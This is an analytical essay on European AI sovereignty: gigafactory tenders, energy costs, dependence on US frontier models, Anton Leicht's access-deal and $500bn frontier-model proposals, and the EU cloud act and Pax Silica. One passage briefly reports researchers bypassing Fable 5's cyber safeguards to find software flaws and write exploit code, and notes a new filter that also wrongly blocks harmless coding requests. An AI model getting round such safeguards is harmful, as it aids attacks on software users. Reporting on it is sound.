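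But EuroHPC also wants each site to handle the "complete lifecycle" of very large models, from development to large-scale inference, and it still promises frontier training in its press release. In effect, the EU has chosen all four of Leicht's targets at once. This would hardly reassure him, since he argues that they require different data centres.

The tender's rules contain some of these conflicts. Sieker explains that the first phase of training a frontier model usually needs one very large, closely connected cluster. Operators can spread inference and some later training across several sites. EuroHPC allows a gigafactory to have sites in different countries as long as one of them reaches the minimum size by itself. Dividing the chips this way makes political sense and may work well for inference, but it leaves fewer of them together for training. The preference for the newest chips,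 by contrast, helps most with training and may be an expensive way to run ordinary models. It is easier to defend where electricity is expensive, since newer chips do more work for the same power.

The gigafactories will use American chips, which also limits how much sovereignty they can give Europe. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to help the winning bidders get hardware. In *EU plans for AI (giga)factories* (2025), Renda and Kyosovska of the Brussels think tank CEPS examine the risks of relying mostly on one supplier for such components. A European operator can protect its customers' data from foreign courts, but it still depends on the US government to approve chip shipments.

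### Who will use the chips

Sieker's study reaches a similar conclusion to Leicht's on commercial grounds. Only the leading AI labs need gigafactory-scale computing, and American data centres of this size often have such a lab as their "anchor customer", which uses enough capacity to make the project profitable. Mistral is Europe's only candidate for this role. By October 2025, it had trained two of the 36 models known to have used more than 10²⁵ operations, while American labs had trained 28.

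Sieker therefore recommends serving many smaller customers, such as manufacturers, start-ups and universities. These customers could also rent from "neoclouds", private companies that specialise in AI chips and often charge low prices, so a gigafactory would have to offer something extra, such as ready-made software and help with getting started. He also wants bidders to estimate their customers' workloads before anybody builds. Leicht asks governments for much the same. The main difference is that Sieker would accept a broad group of paying customers as a sufficient purpose, while Leicht wants a national strategy that explains why these customers need domestic computing power.

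EuroHPC seems to have accepted part of this advice. Bidders must show customer interest, for example through letters of intent or signed contracts. However, Open Future points out that those customers don't have to be European. American cloud companies can act as anchor customers, and the sovereignty conditions may not apply to the services they run there. The EU could end up guaranteeing income to data centres that depend on the companies whose dominance it wants to reduce. Bidders must present a plan for widening their customer base over time, but an operator whose site is full of well-paying American customers will have little commercial reason to do so quickly.

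Deutsche Telekom's experience suggests that European demand exists on a smaller scale. The first stage of its Munich data centre is already fully booked, with customers including Siemens and Daimler Truck. The company is spending almost €250 million to double the number of chips, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, and Bavaria's premier praised the project for using no state money. Yet Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, has set conditions for bidding to build a gigafactory because he thinks the tender promises too little use of the site. Höttges may be bargaining for better terms, but he knows this market better than most, and his doubts are about filling a site several times the size of the one in Munich.

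### Electricity and permits

Leicht doubts that Europe can run data centres cheaply even if it finds the customers. Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in America and China, according to a Commission report that McNeil cites. The CEPS researchers compared data on electricity prices, patents, publications, start-up investment and job vacancies. They found that the EU was building its AI factories mostly outside the leading centres of AI work and was not making full use of places with favourable energy conditions. The gigafactories could repeat this pattern. EuroHPC expects to spread them across at least seven countries, and Ursula von der Leyen has hinted that countries with an AI factory might get priority.

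The price of electricity may matter less than this suggests. With their servers and cooling, 100,000 H100s draw roughly 140 megawatts. At an assumed €100 per megawatt-hour, that costs about €120 million a year, and a competitor paying a half or a third of the price would save €60 to €80 million. But the Commission estimates that each gigafactory will cost at least €4 to €5 billion, and recovering that in five years would take €800 million to €1 billion a year. Chips and buildings therefore make up most of the cost, though expensive power is still a real handicap in a market with thin margins.

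A site that stands idle for a year because it has no grid connection could lose a year's use of its chips, which is worth many times the difference in electricity costs. Leicht warned that Western democracies might have enough chips but too few places to run them, because of slow permits, weak grids and public opposition. Germany's economy minister, Katherina Reiche, similarly warned in Munich after the American midterm elections against letting legitimate worries turn into blanket opposition. Data centres had been a major issue in that campaign. According to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, many American municipalities had imposed moratoriums or building conditions after residents protested about the centres' use of electricity and water.

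EU purchase guarantees do little about these problems, because public buyers pay for computing time only once a site is running. National and local authorities largely control planning permission and grid connections, so reforms there could help every data centre in a country, including those, like Telekom's, that need no subsidy. For countries that mainly want more computing power, these reforms should probably come before a larger EU fund. Governments would still have to decide what the gigafactories are for, but a wrong guess would be less expensive because private companies would be building more of the capacity at their own risk.

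## Buying American models or building a European one

The gigafactories would give Europeans chips, but no frontier model to run on them. European companies and governments rely on American developers for those models. In June 2026, the US government cut Europeans off from one of the best models for almost three weeks.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a cyberdefence programme. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either version, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

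The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everybody. Its other models kept working, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. The company has an interest in playing down the danger, but it says the government's testers also found the safeguards very strong.

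On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both versions. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government wider early access to future models so that officials could test them before release.

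Foreign partners in Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the Trump administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models. Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

More than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts had signed an open letter against the restrictions within a week of the order, according to GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* complains that Washington had branded its allies as adversaries and encouraged them to respond in kind.

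Leicht thinks Washington barely considered its allies, and that officials were worried about domestic cybersecurity and used export controls because these worked fastest. He told 80,000 Hours on 19 June that the episode was "a red herring" in the debate about unequal access, since Americans had lost the model too. That seems too generous. The order distinguished between Americans and foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which customers were American. A week after the interview, American organisations were also the first to get Mythos 5 back.

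### From import deals to scarce access

Since February, Leicht had been advising governments to prepare for interruptions. In *Import Imperatives* (2026), he recommends buying frontier AI through several long-term deals and keeping some weaker models at home. He argues that Europe needs the best models because its companies, officials and cyberdefenders will face people who have them. Ordinary subscriptions give a country no guarantee, since developers often change their prices and products. He wants governments to negotiate framework agreements that cover public services and set minimum terms for private companies' contracts.

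The deals should protect against three risks of increasing severity:

- A supplier may raise prices or stop offering its full model. Customers can resist if they have built their software so that they can switch models.
- A supplier short of computing power may serve others first. Buying inference from data centres in several countries makes this less damaging.
- A supplier may cut a country off altogether. Leicht thinks no affordable policy removes this risk, but secure domestic data centres could keep the most sensitive services running. European allies could also jointly support a developer such as Mistral as a fallback.

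He wants support for such developers to stay small. A government that has put a few hundred million into a "frontier" project will be tempted to keep waiting for results, and may force its companies to use a worse product in the meantime.

In March, some Europeans hoped that Anthropic, a frontier AI lab, would move to Europe. The Pentagon had announced that it would label the company a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work. Leicht rejected the idea of a move in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* (2026). Anthropic had around a million chips coming online at a single Amazon project, while all the EU's public supercomputers together had about 57,000. The company was also preparing to sell shares in New York, and Washington could have blocked it from using American data centres if it left. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* reaches the same conclusion.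 Leicht suggested attracting part of a lab's operations instead, which would bring some tax revenue and give the host something to withhold if the lab broke a contract.

By May he had become more pessimistic. Anthropic had offered an earlier Mythos model only to selected American companies, and OpenAI had restricted a similar one. In *Cut Off* (2026), Leicht predicts that such limits will become normal, for three reasons. Developers want to keep dangerous abilities from criminals and stop rivals from copying their models. They also lack the chips to serve everyone, because each answer from a frontier model uses a lot of computing power. Efficiency gains make last year's abilities cheap, but the newest ones have kept getting more expensive. Finally, he expects that once the US government controls access for security reasons, it will use that control in trade and other disputes.

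Leicht expects each new model to go first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders, then to vetted companies. Everyone else would get it months later, often in a limited form. Mythos 5 has followed this pattern closely, but Anthropic sold Fable 5 worldwide from the first day and again after the shutdown. So far, the lasting restrictions apply mainly to cyber abilities, and ordinary European businesses have lost much less than he feared.

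### Data centres in exchange for access

Leicht's preferred remedy is a trade. A country offers an American company favourable terms for a large data centre, such as cheap energy and quick permits. In return, the company guarantees that it will sell in the host country whatever it sells on the American market. He thinks a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years would be enough to interest a lab. The labs need the computing power, and some would like to depend less on American politics and on American towns that oppose data centres.

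If the lab broke its promise, the host could cut off the electricity, leaving the lab with an expensive building it couldn't use. If Washington ordered the lab to break the promise, the lab would have a reason to lobby for an exemption, and Nvidia might too.

Leicht would sign with companies rather than the US government because the government can reopen a deal over something unrelated. Britain's technology agreement with the United States stalled in December 2025 after American negotiators brought in food safety standards. But companies are not especially reliable partners either. OpenAI retreated from its part of the British plans, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

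The June shutdown is a further reason for doubt, because Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in preventing the order but could not do so. It did get the controls lifted in less than three weeks, after working with officials and changing its safeguards, which suggests that a lab's influence may at least shorten an interruption.

Equal commercial access would not cover restricted models such as Mythos 5. For these, Leicht thinks the host country's companies would have to meet American security standards, including limits on their ties to China. As of June he knew of no country that had secured an access guarantee in return for data centres. Europe would also find it hard to promise a gigawatt of data-centre capacity in two years, because its permits and grid connections are slow.

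### What a European frontier model would cost

Leicht set out the alternative in *The Moonshot* (2026), which he wrote within days of the shutdown. He estimates that a group of middle powers could build a frontier model for about $500 billion over four years. He warns that his figures for chips and data centres may be far off, but thinks they are the right order of magnitude.

| Item | Cost | What the money buys |
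|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300bn | About 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, using 5–6 gigawatts |
| Political compensation | $80bn | Electricity subsidies, payments to host regions and to people the project harms |
| Staff | $65bn | Founders, senior researchers and about 3,000 technical staff |
| Existing companies | $25bn | The useful parts of developers such as Mistral and Cohere |
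| Early computing power | $25bn | Rented chips and public supercomputers, until the new sites open |
| Energy | $13bn | $3bn for electricity, $10bn for power generation and grids |
| Outside coding agents | $3bn | American agents for the first 18 months |
| **Total** | **$486–511bn** | |

The largest item assumes that the project needs about as much computing power as one major American lab has already scheduled. The project would serve fewer customers than that lab but might need more chips for research, and it would pay extra because it has little experience of building data centres. Leicht rejects comparisons with Chinese models that supposedly cost a few million dollars to train, because those figures cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it or the coding agents that help with the research.

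Some of the smaller items don't add up. Leicht allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but their pay over four years would total only $3–5 billion. His $3 billion electricity budget looks too low. At €100 per megawatt-hour, running 5 gigawatts continuously costs about €4.4 billion a year, so the budget would not cover even one year with all the sites open. These errors partly cancel out, and both are small compared with the effect of a 20 per cent increase in the cost of chips and data centres, which would add $55–60 billion to the total.

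Delay matters more. Leicht told 80,000 Hours in June that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion to the price, because chips would be scarcer and the labs would be further ahead. By that estimate, the price is now about $600 billion.

Europe could afford this. The original estimate is $125 billion a year, about 0.6 per cent of the EU's annual output, and Leicht compares it to Germany's special debt packages. Governments would also own the resulting company and could later sell some of their shares. But he doubts that any finance ministry would pay for such a speculative project, with no clear customers and a serious risk of American retaliation.

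### The coalition and its protection against Washington

No country could pay for the project or withstand American pressure alone. Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. He would like Britain, Japan and South Korea to join, but expects them to protect their relationships with Washington. Members would have to commit most of their money at the start, with no right to take it back, because the United States would try to lure them away one at a time.

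The project would work like a private lab. A small group of respected researchers would run it, and it would recruit heavily from American labs, since former employees bring those labs' methods. Each government would appoint one senior official to deal with the lab, so that ministries would not interfere in the research.

The hardest part is getting the chips. Nvidia would be willing to sell them, but Washington could block the sales. Leicht therefore proposes a "coercion shield," in which the coalition would respond to a block by withholding the machines and materials that American chip companies need. He aims this threat at Nvidia as much as at the government, because Nvidia would suffer first and has influence in the White House. He also hopes that American officials will expect the project to fail and so will not try to stop it before the chips arrive.

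The shield has two weaknesses. Its strongest version needs memory chips from East Asia, but Leicht himself doubts that South Korea or Japan would join. Without them, the coalition would rely mainly on ASML, which has a poor record as a source of leverage. The Dutch government has restricted ASML's exports mostly at America's request, to keep advanced machines from China, and the company makes a key part of those machines in California. Leicht accepts that such bottlenecks are of limited use in normal conditions, but he thinks they would work better if a whole coalition used them to press one modest demand.

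The other weakness is that Leicht justifies the project by saying that "no interdependence and rational economic incentive truly binds" the current administration, but the shield works only if the administration, or Nvidia on its behalf, responds to economic incentives. If either does, the coalition could use the same threat to bargain for access to American models and save most of the $500 billion.

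This seems a better first use of pooled bottlenecks, and Leicht has recommended joint negotiations for access. Still, one reason to prefer chips is that a country can keep using them once they are installed, whereas it needs continued American permission to use a model on American servers. The coalition would therefore have to keep its threat credible for a few years to get the chips, but indefinitely to protect its access to models.

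Neither approach protects Europe from retaliation in other areas. The United States could raise tariffs or reduce its intelligence sharing and support for Ukraine, and Leicht says no clever AI policy solves this.

### Why Leicht rejects a cheaper version

Leicht thinks it is useless, as a route to sovereignty, to compromise by funding a cheaper European model that closely follows the best ones. If Washington restricts access to the best models, a follower can neither keep up nor protect Europe against rivals that have them. Without such restrictions, Europe can buy the best models instead.

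He also doubts that the Americans would welcome an open European model, even as an alternative to Chinese ones. If it stayed four months behind American models, American companies would have only that long to sell each advance before a free competitor appeared, and American security agencies would have only that long to prepare for criminals getting the same abilities.

His dilemma leaves out temporary and partial restrictions, which are what Europe has experienced so far. In June, European users lost one model for less than three weeks and kept access to Anthropic's weaker ones. If Washington had cut those off too, a decent domestic model could have kept many hospitals and offices running. Leicht told Axios for *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that open Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some applications. A European model could serve the same purpose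 with fewer security worries.

This is the strongest argument for states building models themselves. A government can pay for a back-up model that makes no profit, much as it pays for an army, and can train it on confidential data without sending that data abroad. Leicht accepts many of these benefits and supports modest help for fast-followers. He objects to a large public project that promises to reach the frontier but lacks the money to do so, and accuses the European Commission of repeatedly weakening good ideas in this way.

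### What Leicht actually recommends

*The Moonshot* is easy to misread as a call to start building. According to the summary of his interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht thinks middle powers should "band together and build their own frontier models", but Reed (2026) adds further down that he thinks this probably won't happen.

Leicht thinks that if frontier AI proves decisive and America proves unreliable, Europe can only be certain of not losing out if it has its own frontier model. But he expects nobody to build one, and he still prefers to manage Europe's dependence through access deals, American investment and closer ties between European industry and American labs.

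Leicht told 80,000 Hours that he would change his mind if Washington blocked the access deals or restricted chips for allied data centres, and if governments showed that they really wanted to build. But the project gets more expensive during the wait for this evidence, and if America restricts its allies' access to chips, it will not readily sell them 3 million.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

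The EU's plans combine parts of both strategies. On 3 June, nine days before the shutdown, the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. The act is meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and support European cloud and AI technology, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). The act would also give public bodies criteria for judging whether a cloud service is sufficiently protected from foreign control.

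Leicht would welcome the extra capacity, particularly if governments asked American companies for access guarantees before letting them build. It is harder to judge what he would think of the rules for public bodies, because he recommends secure domestic systems for sensitive work but warns against making public bodies use inferior European products.

Critics disagree about how much the proposal would change. The technology lobby CCIA attacks it in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026). In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Irion and Zuzanna Warso conclude that it is more likely to preserve the status quo. They argue that the Commission treats dependence on foreign suppliers as a matter of information security and sets a legal threshold that leaves out much of the public sector. If they are right, the Act would do little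 to protect weak European products, but also little to reduce dependence.

The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November, says that several European groups support it and that the groups objecting are mostly non-European. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that month on lawmakers' efforts to reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers.

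### Joining Pax Silica

Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals, is closer to what Leicht has in mind. The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined at a summit in Washington on 23 June, according to RANE's *Brussels Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica Alliance* (2026). Fable 5 was still unavailable then. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* notes that France had called the pact colonisation, and that the EU had only recently presented its plans for technological sovereignty. The Commission sees no conflict between the pact and those plans, and describes international cooperation as part of technological sovereignty in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

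Leicht had largely welcomed the initiative when Washington launched it in December 2025. In *Forging a Pax Silica* (2025), he argues that an alliance in which each side needs the other's technology may survive political quarrels better than one based on shared values. But he feared that Washington would add unrelated demands, as it had with Britain. He also noted that America wants to make at home what it seeks from its allies. If ASML's partnership with the United States taught American companies to build its machines, the Netherlands would lose the advantage that made it a valuable partner.

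The EU still has that advantage after signing the declaration. The text is not legally binding and leaves the EU free to regulate as it likes, according to Agence Europe's *EU member states set to authorise Commission*. The Commission joined on the understanding that an EU–US statement from August 2025 guarantees Europe's access to advanced chips, and it planned to ask Washington to confirm this access, without export restrictions. That guarantee would help the gigafactories and would be even more valuable to anyone attempting Leicht's $500 billion project. It would not have kept Fable 5 available in June, because it covers chips, not models. To protect its access to models, the EU would need to ask for the equal access that Leicht recommends, and to do so while America still needs European machines.
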